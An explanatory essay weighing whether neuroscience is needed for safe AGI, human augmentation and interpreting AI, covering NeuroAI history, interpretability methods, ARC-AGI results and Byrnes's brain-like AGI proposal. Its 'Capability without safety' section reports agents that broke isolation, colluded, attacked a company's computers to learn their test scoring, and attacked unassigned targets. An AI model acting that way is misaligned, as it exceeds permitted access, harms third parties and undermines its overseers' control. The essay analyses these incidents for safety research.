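# Is neuroscience needed for safe AGI, human augmentation and the interpretation of AI?

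## Three questions, and what it would mean for neuroscience to be needed

Neuroscience is the study of nervous systems, from single nerve cells to whole brains. Artificial intelligence (AI) has borrowed from it for decades. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* gives examples such as the artificial neuron, networks that process an image in stages as the visual system does, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) collects statements from researchers who met at a workshop in August 2025. One of them, Blake Richards of McGill University, recalls an older school of AI that wrote logical rules by hand and expected little from brain research. That school had the early successes, but the brain-inspired approach has since come to dominate. Researchers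 now use the word NeuroAI for work that joins the two fields.

Some researchers and company founders believe that people must understand the human brain before they can build safe general AI, raise their own abilities enough to keep up with it, or understand its decisions. Others respond that people can do all three without this understanding, or that brain research adds dangers of its own.

### The claims about safety, augmentation and interpretation

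The safety claim is that nobody can build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) without understanding the brain. AGI means an AI system that can do most intellectual work that people can do. An AI system is safe if it does what its developers and users intend, behaves acceptably in unfamiliar situations, and leaves people able to check it. The bluntest wording comes from the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins, but it is about intelligence rather than safety. It is the title of Choe Lab's *We'll never have true AI without first understanding the brain* (2021), a seminar notice for a magazine article about him.

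Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) do write about safety in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*. They propose that developers should add three things to current AI systems that models of the brain already include: actions, a structure that builds wholes out of parts, and a memory for episodes. Saying that developers should add these leaves open whether another design would work as well. Steven Byrnes claims in *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* that if programmers one day build an AGI that learns as the brain does, they will have to decide what it finds rewarding.

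Human augmentation means raising human abilities above their normal level with devices, genes or other technical means. The augmentation claim is that this also requires understanding the brain. proto.life (2017) profiled Bryan Johnson, who by his own account had put $100 million into Kernel, a company that set out to build a brain prosthetic and to read and write what he called "neural code". Johnson makes the argument from capability gaps, saying that humanity's future depends on whether human intelligence can keep up with the technology it creates.

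Interpretability research explains an AI system's behaviour by what happens inside it. The interpretation claim is that such explanations depend on what neuroscientists have learned about explaining brains. The engineer Ali Minai makes a related argument about communication in a statement that Fellous and colleagues published. He argues that people and AI agents can work well together only if each has a fair idea of how the other thinks. Since a shared language does not guarantee this, he concludes that AI should think as much like people as possible.

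Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. For example, engineers might build a safe AGI and still be unable to increase human intelligence.

### What "needed" can mean

Bakers made leavened bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast is alive. One such loaf is enough to show that bread doesn't require microbiology. Microbiology is still useful to bakers, because manufacturers use it to produce yeast that raises dough quickly and predictably. It isn't sufficient for bread, which also takes flour and an oven. The quickest route depends on the baker's starting point and purpose. A recipe is quicker for tonight's dinner, but a laboratory may be quicker for someone who wants a million identical loaves.

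Neuroscience is necessary for a goal if nobody can reach the goal without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the goal. It is useful if it makes success more likely, or the result better or cheaper. It is the quickest route if no other approach reaches the goal sooner. People who argue about brains and AI often switch between these meanings within a paragraph.

Necessity is the easiest of them to refute, because one counterexample is enough, but the counterexample has to achieve the goal in question. A very capable AI system built without brain research would count against Hawkins's statement, but it would not refute the safety claim unless somebody showed that the system was also safe. *Position Paper* (2025) proposes a standard for how safe it must be, called "bounded alignment", which requires an agent's behaviour to be acceptable almost always, to almost everyone it affects. This is about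 what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals. If "safe" meant perfect control, perhaps no system would ever qualify, with or without neuroscience, and nobody could test the safety claim.

The counterexample must also have been built without neuroscience, and people disagree about how much the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, owes to the brain. It owes little, according to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. Rao and colleagues trace its central mechanism, called attention, to the concept of attention in human cognition. Both can be correct. The designers may have taken a concept from psychology, but they did not have to understand how brains produce attention to use it, and the three claims are about whether that kind of understanding is needed.

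Fellous and colleagues offer a real argument for necessity. They hypothesise that a general intelligence needs a body, physical or simulated, through which it acts on its surroundings and senses the results, although a body alone may not suffice. They base this partly on the fact that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. This is weak support, because an observer in 1800 could have used the same reasoning to conclude that a powered flying machine must flap its wings. Richards uses flight to make a more modest point, that brains and AI systems share problems, such as working out which of many connections deserves credit for a good result, just as birds and aeroplanes both have to deal with lift and friction. Shared problems give researchers in the two fields a reason to read each other's papers, which suggests that neuroscience is useful to AI but doesn't show that it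 is needed.

*Confusion about neuroscience cognitive science as a danger* raises the underlying question of whether a given property of the brain is one that designers might merely want or one that any intelligent system must have. Only the second kind could show that neuroscience is needed, and even then, engineers might discover the property without studying the brain. Prediction, if it is essential to intelligence, is an example. Rao and colleagues describe how, while neuroscientists were searching the brain for signals of prediction and error, AI researchers independently found that they could train powerful systems by having them predict the next piece of text.

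Opinions on the quickest route differ even among people sympathetic to NeuroAI. Tobi Delbruck, who builds electronic sensors and circuits modelled on nervous systems, told the same workshop that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back" while ordinary digital chips kept improving. A later paper with the same main title, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), calls NeuroAI the most likely source of the next set of ideas in AI, arguing that every major change of architecture came from places where scientists were free to explore alternatives. That argument supports giving scientists this freedom, but brain research is only one of the alternatives they could explore.

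### Artificial neurons, training and reward

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is the constant. A common choice of *f* turns every negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The weights correspond loosely to the strengths of the connections between nerve cells. An artificial neural network joins many of these units, usually in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

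Training sets the weights. The computer runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output (the loss), calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this a huge number of times. For a large language model, the examples are text and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers often add a stage of reinforcement learning, which gives the model's outputs a score called a reward and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Byrnes describes the brain as having a reward function too, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good.

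A trained network's abilities are stored in its weights, which number in the billions in a language model, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Developers can read every weight and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

### Findings, data, methods and theories

Neuroscience can supply findings, data and theories. One finding, which Rao and colleagues cite, comes from recordings in mice. Activity in almost every region of the cortex, including regions that textbooks class as sensory, reflected a movement the animal was about to make. The data include the responses of thousands of neurons to thousands of pictures, and engineers can train a network directly on them. One theory is predictive coding, which Rao and colleagues favour. It describes the cortex as a hierarchy in which higher areas send predictions down and lower areas send back the errors.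 In this theory, the errors quickly correct the brain's current estimate of the world and slowly adjust its connections.

Neuroscience can also supply methods for interpreting AI. To find out what a nerve cell responds to, a neuroscientist may vary a stimulus step by step, such as by turning a line through a range of angles, and plot the cell's activity at each step. The plot is called a tuning curve. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers applied this method to an image-recognition network. They first looked for the images that most excited each unit and found some units that seemed to respond to curves. Tuning curves then confirmed that each of these units preferred curves at a certain orientation. Finally, the researchers set the weights of a small circuit by hand, and it reproduced the main behaviour of the trained one.

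A person can plot the tuning curve of an artificial neuron without knowing anything about the cortex. Success with this kind of method is evidence that neuroscience offers useful tools, but it does not support the strict form of the interpretation claim. Not all of the tools transfer to AI, either. Mineault and colleagues note that neuroscientists designed many of them for noisy and partial recordings, whereas AI researchers can read and alter every weight and activation. They also acknowledge that interpretability researchers may already have learned much of what they could from neuroscience.

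### Marr's three levels

The most widely shared of these intellectual tools is a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr held that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level concerns the representations it uses (the patterns that stand for things) and the steps it applies to them. The implementation level concerns the physical parts, or the code, that carry out those steps.

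*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies the scheme to machine learning. One of its examples is the Deep Q-Network, a program that learned to play video games from the screen image. At the computational level, the program's problem is to choose, for each screen, the move that will bring the most reward in the long run. At the algorithmic level, it estimates the future score for every possible move. After each move, it corrects that move's estimate towards the points just won plus the best future score it expects from the new screen. The implementation level includes the number of layers, the settings and the software, all of which another programmer could change while keeping the same algorithm.

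*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues against stopping there, because the description covers how the program learns but leaves out what the finished network does. If we ask Marr's questions about the finished network without interpreting it further, the answers are trivial: the representations are lists of numbers, and the algorithm is the whole chain of arithmetic from input to output. An informative answer would be, for example, that certain numbers track the ball's position and that later layers use them to compute where to move the paddle.

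According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), understanding a neural system ultimately requires all three of Marr's levels, even if no single study can cover them. This requirement concerns what a full explanation contains. Marr's questions apply to a cash register as well as to a cortex, so a researcher can accept the requirement and answer every question about an AI system without studying a brain.

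### The roadmap for safety

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* makes the fullest case that neuroscience is useful. It evaluates how ideas, data and tools from neuroscience could make AI safer, focusing mainly on future autonomous systems. For each proposal, it describes the method, estimates its effect on safety, assesses its feasibility and recommends work. It states that neuroscience "may" hold important keys to safety, which is a much weaker claim than that neuroscience is a prerequisite.

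They divide safety into parts that DeepMind researchers defined in 2018. Robustness is the ability to cope with unexpected inputs. The Transmitter's essay, by one of the roadmap's authors, illustrates a lack of robustness with an image classifier that confidently labels a chihuahua a microwave after someone adds a little noise to the photograph that no human would notice. Specification means getting a system to do what people mean, even when their words are ambiguous or the reward they chose can be gamed. Assurance, which includes interpretability, is the ability to verify that the system works as intended.

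The first version, from November 2024, assessed seven proposals, and the April 2025 revision added the evolutionary curriculum. In the table, "simulation" marks attempts to reproduce a mind with all its safety-relevant properties at once.

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Train networks to predict neurons' responses, find what makes the responses robust, and build it into AI | Robustness |
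| Build embodied digital twins | Train models on an animal's brain activity and behaviour, and give them a simulated body | Simulation |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its connectome (the map of its neurons and their connections) and its recorded activity | Simulation |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Scale up models of human thought that reason with probabilities | Simulation, assurance |
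| Use brain data to fine-tune AI | Adjust AI systems so that their representations come closer to human ones | Specification, robustness |
| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Train AI through stages modelled on the evolution of animals | Specification |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out from brain data and behaviour what the brain's learning optimises | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Apply neuroscientists' tools to artificial networks, and take AI researchers' tools back to the brain | Assurance |

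Mineault and colleagues raise the objection that humans are a poor model of safety in a section headed "Are Humans Safe?" People wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. Even a copy of an exemplary person might behave differently once its circumstances changed, just as identical twins lead different lives. Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend copying only selected properties, such as robust perception, cooperation and the ability to infer what others think, and warn that some attempts to replicate neural systems could increase risk.

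Selection requires knowing which properties of the brain are critical for safety, and Mineault and colleagues concede that this is very hard to forecast. *Confusion about neuroscience cognitive science as a danger* raises the further worry that knowledge of the brain tailored to AI will do more for capability than for safety, since more people are in a position to use it for capability. Mineault and colleagues respond by favoring proposals that improve safety without drastically increasing capability, but this cannot control what others do with the published results.

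Most of the proposals in the table also depend on recordings of brain activity, which accumulate slowly. By the roadmap's estimates, the number of neurons scientists can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power devoted to AI doubles every six to ten months. Such figures are the basis of the argument from speed, which is that powerful AI may arrive long before anyone understands the brain, so a safety plan that depends on that understanding will come too late.

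## Frontier language models: general capability without a theory of the brain

Developers built frontier language models, the most capable general AI systems available, before anyone understood the brain. Their success is evidence against the need for neuroscience, but its strength depends partly on how much the developers had already borrowed from the field.

### What AI took from the brain

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that each nerve cell is a logic device and that a network of them can compute whether statements are true or false. They were trying to describe the nervous system and laid the foundation of AI by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). They needed only one fact from physiology, that a neuron either fires or doesn't. Frank Rosenblatt later turned their model into a machine that learned. Statisticians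 independently arrived at much the same arithmetic. Logistic regression, which they use to estimate things like a patient's chance of recovery, is a single artificial neuron with an S-shaped activation function. Engineers could therefore have invented the artificial neuron without studying the brain, though they would have had less reason to connect thousands of them.

The convolutional network, long the standard design for recognising images, owes much more to neuroscience experiments. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and found that some responded to a line at a particular angle in one small part of the visual field, while others responded to the same line anywhere within a larger area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers of units modelled on these two kinds of cell, and Yann LeCun trained networks of this type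 to read handwriting. A convolutional layer slides one small grid of weights across the picture, so a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it everywhere.

The April 2026 paper *NeuroAI and Beyond*, by Anthony Zador and thirty others, describes each major leap in AI as an insight that somebody extracted from a specific neuroscience finding. Its own account of reinforcement learning doesn't fit this description. In temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed, a program predicts how much reward will follow from its present situation *s*. After each step it calculates an error:

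*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward the program has just received, *V*(*s*) is its old prediction, *V*(*s*′) is its prediction from the new situation, and *γ* is a number slightly below one that discounts later rewards. When *δ* is positive, things went better than expected, and the program raises its prediction. Wolfram Schultz discovered that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal an error of this kind, but as *NeuroAI and Beyond* acknowledges, Sutton and Barto had formalised it independently. They had drawn on psychologists' studies of how animals learn, which concern behaviour and don't require examining the brain. *The promise of NeuroAI* treats this order of events as typical, with engineers solving a hard problem and neuroscientists then using the solution to form theories about the brain. Convolutional networks, however, did not follow this order.

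Replay is borrowed more loosely. The hippocampus, a region that stores memories of episodes, reactivates recent experiences during sleep. The Deep Q-Network likewise stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them. But this also makes sense as engineering, because consecutive screens of a video game are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order tends to forget what it learned earlier. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* lists further parallels, such as the one between dropout, which switches off random units during training, and the failure of synapses to transmit. Here the brain provided at most a hint, since a programmer can test within hours whether dropout helps without knowing why synapses fail.

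### What the transformer took

About a decade ago, the brain-inspired choice for language was the recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. The transformer replaced it after 2017. A transformer looks at all the available words at once and uses attention to decide how much each of them should affect the others. For every token, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The influence of token *j* on token *i* is

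*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over all the tokens that token *i* may draw on. The new representation of token *i* is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its influence. In "Anna lent Maria a bicycle because she had two", a trained model can give "Anna" a large influence on "she".

*NeuroAI and Beyond* connects the transformer's attention mechanism to a principle of the cortex, that a brain must direct its limited processing resources to the inputs that matter. The resemblance is weak, because attention doesn't save a standard transformer any resources. The model calculates the influence of every permitted pair of tokens, including those that turn out not to matter. *NeuroAI and Beyond* elsewhere criticizes transformers for doing dense calculations at every step, whatever the input.

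Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, used citations to study how neuroscience and AI influence each other. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), he concludes that the link is real and growing but narrow. Much of what AI takes from neuroscience consists of classical concepts, and the machinery behind AI's recent achievements owes neuroscience "surprisingly little". Citations are an imperfect measure, as one reply published by The Transmitter points out, because an engineer who trained in a neuroscience laboratory may use what she learned there without citing anyone. The reply suggests tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields instead. That could show that neuroscience had more influence than Duarte found, but influence through people and old concepts would not show that AI depends on new discoveries about the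 brain.

### The bitter lesson

Ankit Patel, who works in both neuroscience and computer engineering in Houston, argued for this decoupling at a National Academies forum in March 2023. In his slides, *Neuroscience → AI* (Patel, 2023), he calls it a hard truth that "Engineering Intelligence doesn't seem to require a really deep understanding of Intelligence". He argues that it mostly needs more data and computing power. An AI engineer works on things like the architecture, the loss function, the quality of the training data and the tests, and can experiment with all of them on a computer. Patel had worked on MICrONS, a large project to map and record part of a mouse's visual cortex, and he asked why it had not had a bigger impact on AI.

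He based his explanation on Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton observed that AI researchers have often built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then stalls, and the breakthrough comes from a rival method that uses more computation. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that keep improving as computation grows. In chess, for example, programs that searched through huge numbers of positions overtook programs that relied more on human ideas about good play.

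The bitter lesson is a generalisation from history about programs built on how people *think* they think. A learning algorithm copied from the brain could be just as general as an engineered one, and might also improve with more computation. So the lesson counts against writing a theory of human reasoning into a program, but less clearly against studying the brain to find a better learning algorithm. Adam Marblestone, formerly of Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, discusses this second possibility in *Adam Marblestone*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His hunch is that AI researchers prefer mathematically simple loss functions, while evolution may have built much more complicated ones into the brain.

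Ankit Patel concludes that funders should be far more sceptical when applicants promise that an expensive animal experiment will advance AI. He distinguishes these experiments from ideas from neuroscience, which are cheap to try on a computer. He says he has no proof that such experiments can't advance AI, and he names exceptions that might be worth the cost, including large models trained on the responses of whole brain areas.

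### The results since 2023

When Patel spoke, a sceptic could still answer that language models only recombined text they had seen and would fail on anything new. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI benchmarks test for this with tasks designed to be easy for people but impossible for a program to solve from memory. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive environments, like video games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

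People can solve all the environments in ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) reported a score of 0.50% for the best frontier model. By July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), Anthropic's model of that name had reached 30.16%, along with 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each score came from a different harness, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its moves and manages its context (the text it can draw on at a given moment). The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, so it is the one to use in comparisons. The higher score comes from a harness with context-management features that OpenAI designed.

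Even the lower score is more than a hundred times the best result of the spring. The progress also extends beyond puzzles. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. When that tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, on a slightly different set of problems.

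Developers keep many details of these systems secret, so outsiders cannot rule out that neuroscience research inspired some component. But building them cannot have required a general theory of how brains produce intelligence, because no such theory exists. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI will stay narrow until neuroscientists have explained the brain. It is weaker evidence about AGI, which by most definitions must handle a wider range of work than these tests cover. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

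### A brain-inspired model under test

These results don't show whether brain-inspired systems would do better with the same effort. Researchers can rarely answer this question because two AI systems usually differ in many ways. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of June 2025 is an exception, because researchers tested its components separately.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), Guan Wang and colleagues called their model, HRM, "brain-inspired" because it processes information in a hierarchy and at several speeds, as they believe the brain does. Its low-level module updates quickly and works on details, while its high-level module updates only after several low-level cycles and guides the next round. An outer loop has the model revise its result until another component stops the process. HRM has 27 million weights, compared with billions in a language model, and it learned from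 only about a thousand examples. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1 and said that their results challenged the prevailing preference for models without a hierarchy.

The ARC Prize Foundation then tested HRM on puzzles that it keeps hidden from developers, and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on the hidden set for ARC-AGI-1 (*ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*) and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The first score was impressive for such a small model. To find the source of that score, the foundation ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time and measure how much the performance changes.

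| What ARC Prize examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| The two-speed hierarchy | An ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well |
| The outer loop of repeated improvement | It contributed substantially, above all during training |
| Training on other puzzles | It helped little; most of the score came from learning the specific puzzles in the test |
| Altered copies of the training puzzles (for example, rotated or recoloured) | They were critical, but 300 per puzzle were enough, where the HRM paper used 1,000 |
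| Altered copies when answering | They made little difference |

Every ARC puzzle comes with solved examples, and HRM trained on the solved examples from the same puzzles it was later tested on. The rules allow this because the test answers remain hidden, but it means that HRM acquired little general reasoning skill that it could transfer from one puzzle to another.

The component that gave HRM its name and its link to the brain was therefore close to dispensable. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau developed from HRM, confirms this from the other direction, because it drops the hierarchy and keeps the repetition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how it works. TRM holds the question *x*, its current answer *y* and a set of working notes *z*, which are numbers rather than words. It first revises the notes several times in the light of all three, and then revises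 the answer in the light of the notes:

*z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), repeated *n* times; then *y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*)

It repeats this whole procedure up to 16 times. With only 7 million weights, about a quarter as many as HRM, TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The 45% is best compared with the 41% in the HRM paper, since the 32% comes from the foundation's hidden puzzles. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise concludes from the two systems that the gains may come largely from recurrence, the repeated use of the same network, rather than from hierarchy.

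Recurrence is itself a feature of the brain, so the ablations count against one brain-inspired component rather than all of them. *NeuroAI and Beyond* emphasises that connections running back from higher to lower areas of the cortex are at least as numerous as those running forward, and criticises AI developers for adding more layers instead of reusing a few. But repeatedly improving a rough answer is also one of the oldest techniques in mathematics, and the Babylonians probably used it to find square roots. Wang and colleagues took both features from the brain, and it took an ordinary engineering experiment to show that one mattered and the other hardly did.

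Small recursive models also save less computation than their size suggests. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing weights reduces the number of weights but not the number of calculations, because the computer must still run the network again on every pass. General-purpose language models have since scored far higher than both systems on ARC-AGI-1.

### The case for going back to the brain

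Supporters of NeuroAI mostly accept that today's systems are impressive but point to what they can't do. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) called for investment in basic NeuroAI research to speed up progress in AI. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must deal with its surroundings as skilfully as the living one. They reasoned that language and chess are recent human specialities, whereas the abilities to move, perceive and survive are shared by all animals and were refined over hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

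*NeuroAI and Beyond* updates this case after four years of rapid progress in language models. It identifies three gaps: AI systems handle the physical world badly, they stop learning when training ends, and they use too much energy and data. On the first, it notes that no existing system can go into an unfamiliar kitchen, separate an egg and make an omelette. It recommends designing a robot's body and controller together, as evolution did. Springy tendons, for example, store and release energy during walking, so the nervous system has less to control. It also recommends layers of control like those in the body, where the spinal cord pulls a hand away from a hot stove in milliseconds while slower regions make plans.

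The kitchen is a good test, and frontier models would fail it today, but this shows only that the problem is unsolved. Roboticists can use springs and fast reflexes without a theory of the spinal cord, and engineers have long built machines in layers, with a simple safety mechanism beneath a more complicated controller. The authors expect the gaps to persist even in larger models trained with more data and computation. Sceptics expected the same of several benchmarks that models have since mastered, though scaling is harder here because robots and data on physical contact are scarce.

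David Sussillo, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford. The Transmitter's interview with him, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), describes how AI and neuroscience have diverged and might still converge. In the magazine's summary, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience "may still unveil secrets for AI" in the long term. That is a much weaker claim than saying AI cannot advance without neuroscience. It justifies funding neuroscience patiently, but is a poor basis for a plan that has to work within a few years.

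### Flourish, energy and continual learning

Some investors are betting on a shorter wait. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who helped create Internet Explorer, founded Flourish in 2025 with the former Amazon executive Rob Williams. In April, Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the company was seeking money to develop energy-efficient AI. In June, SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), citing Wired, reported that it had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Bezos, at a $2.5 billion valuation. Flourish is setting up a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and plans to study cortical columns, groups of neurons that many researchers regard as basic processing units of the cortex. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

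The company says that a server-grade graphics card, the kind of chip that runs AI models, uses about 30 times as much energy as the human brain to process information. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts and one such card draws about 600, so the figure seems to compare power consumption without accounting for how much useful work each does. A card that answers questions for many people at once may use less energy per answer than a person thinking about each one.

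*NeuroAI and Beyond* makes a starker comparison, between the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours it takes to train a frontier model and the brain's 20 watts. The first figure is an amount of energy and the second is a rate, so they can't be compared directly. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, so training one model takes as much energy as some 14,000 brains use in that time. But people can copy a trained model, unlike a trained brain. If 100 million people use the model, its training takes half a kilowatt-hour per person, about what a brain uses in a day. Running the model uses more energy each time, so a more efficient design would save money year after year.

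Saving energy is thus a good commercial reason to study the brain, which shows that computing with far less energy is physically possible. But high energy use isn't evidence that AGI needs neuroscience, since developers have so far managed to pay for the electricity. Other companies are pursuing efficiency without studying brains. SiliconANGLE mentions Cartesia AI, whose models are based on mathematics that engineers first developed for navigation in space.

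Continual learning is the more interesting of Flourish's aims. Developers usually freeze a language model's weights when training ends, so the model can keep repeating the same mistake. If they simply train it further on new material, it tends to lose some of what it had learned before. The brain seems to avoid this by dividing learning between two systems. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly stores individual episodes, and the cortex slowly learns general patterns as the hippocampus replays many episodes to it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* proposes building AI with several memory systems of this kind. It dismisses current remedies, such as letting a model look up documents or giving it a longer context, as workarounds that "simulate memory without implementing learning".

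The two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that workarounds can achieve more than this implies. A player in those environments has to learn from experience, and better management of the model's context was enough to raise Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% without copying the hippocampus. The benchmark doesn't test learning that accumulates over months, as a doctor's does from one patient to the next. A design based on the brain might well be better at that kind of learning.

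Flourish says it will put a model that "can learn continuously" on consumer devices before the breakthrough it expects from its laboratory. If it succeeds, that model will presumably draw more on existing ideas than on findings from the new microscopes. An electron microscope shows the structure of preserved tissue in extremely fine detail but not its activity, so the company will also have to infer the brain's algorithm from its wiring. The $500 million reflects investors' hopes for this approach and is not yet evidence that it works.

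### Capability without safety

Ankit Patel, who argued that engineers can build intelligence without understanding it, also told the forum that neuroscience and "Neuroscience-like thinking" are essential to developing AI responsibly. He had an interest in saying so, because he co-founded Audit AI, a company that sells tools for checking AI systems. But the two positions are consistent, since people can build something useful without understanding it well enough to make it safe. *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares language models to steam engines, which people ran long before they had a science of heat. The early engines did useful work, but some exploded. Developers still correct a model's behaviour largely by trial and error.

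In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the computers of the company Hugging Face during a test of their computer security skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test would be scored. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that Astra, from the next generation of models, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's protective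 filters, so the figures describe the model's own tendencies rather than what the public would encounter.

Frontier models therefore show that capable AI doesn't need a theory of the brain, but they don't show that safe AI can do without one. Their failures don't show that safe AI needs one either, because nobody has demonstrated that neuroscience would have prevented them. Keeping agents isolated from one another is an ordinary computer security problem. It is harder to explain why training produced agents that pursued a score beyond the limits of their task. That question is about how a learning system acquires its goals, which is where some researchers think studying the brain would help most.

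## Steven Byrnes's proposal: copying the brain's social drives into an AI's reward function

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, taught himself neuroscience largely to find out how a brain comes to care about other people. He hopes the answer will help programmers build an AI that cares about people too. He first published his online series on the subject in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. His claim is about safety, and it applies only if AGI turns out to work like a brain. He doesn't claim that AGI is impossible without neuroscience.

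### Brain-like AGI

In the opening part of the series, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes defines brain-like AGI as AI that is intelligent for the same underlying reasons as people, because it uses similar algorithms. Researchers might copy these algorithms from the brain or invent them independently. The program need not simulate nerve cells, and it would not reproduce any particular person. It could also leave out much of the brain. Some people born without a cerebellum hold jobs and live independently, so an AGI could presumably manage without a copy of one.

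Byrnes expects developers to leave out whatever they can, including compassion. A company that wants a machine to invent things has good reason to copy whatever makes people inventive, but much less reason to copy whatever makes them feel sorry for a crying child. He points out that some sociopaths run companies and do good science. He therefore expects the first brain-like AGIs to have "radically nonhuman motivations" unless somebody works to prevent it.

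Byrnes thinks there is a well over 50% chance that AGI will be brain-like enough for his series to matter, though he adds "who knows, really". When pressed for a date, he says 5 to 25 years, or possibly more or less. He doesn't count today's language models as brain-like, and many AI researchers would give his scenario much lower odds.

### The learning and steering systems

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning system includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain. In his view, it starts life like an untrained neural network, with random connections and useless output, and learns everything from experience. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its circuits in detail. It contains reflexes, such as vomiting, and innate drives, such as hunger, which make up the brain's reward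 function.

Together, the two systems do what AI researchers call model-based reinforcement learning. The learning system builds a model of the world by predicting the next sensory inputs. The steering system sends it positive or negative rewards, and the learning system uses its model to plan actions that will bring more positive rewards. A child who touches a hot stove gets a negative reward and afterwards avoids even planning to touch it.

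Byrnes holds that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the steering system. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, he supports this with a thought experiment about MuZero, a program that learned to play games through planning and reward. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. This shows that such a program needs some reward, but people could still lack an innate reward for kindness and learn to be kind because kindness gets them other things. Byrnes has more direct evidence from rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and friendly contact. He expects the same to be true of humans.

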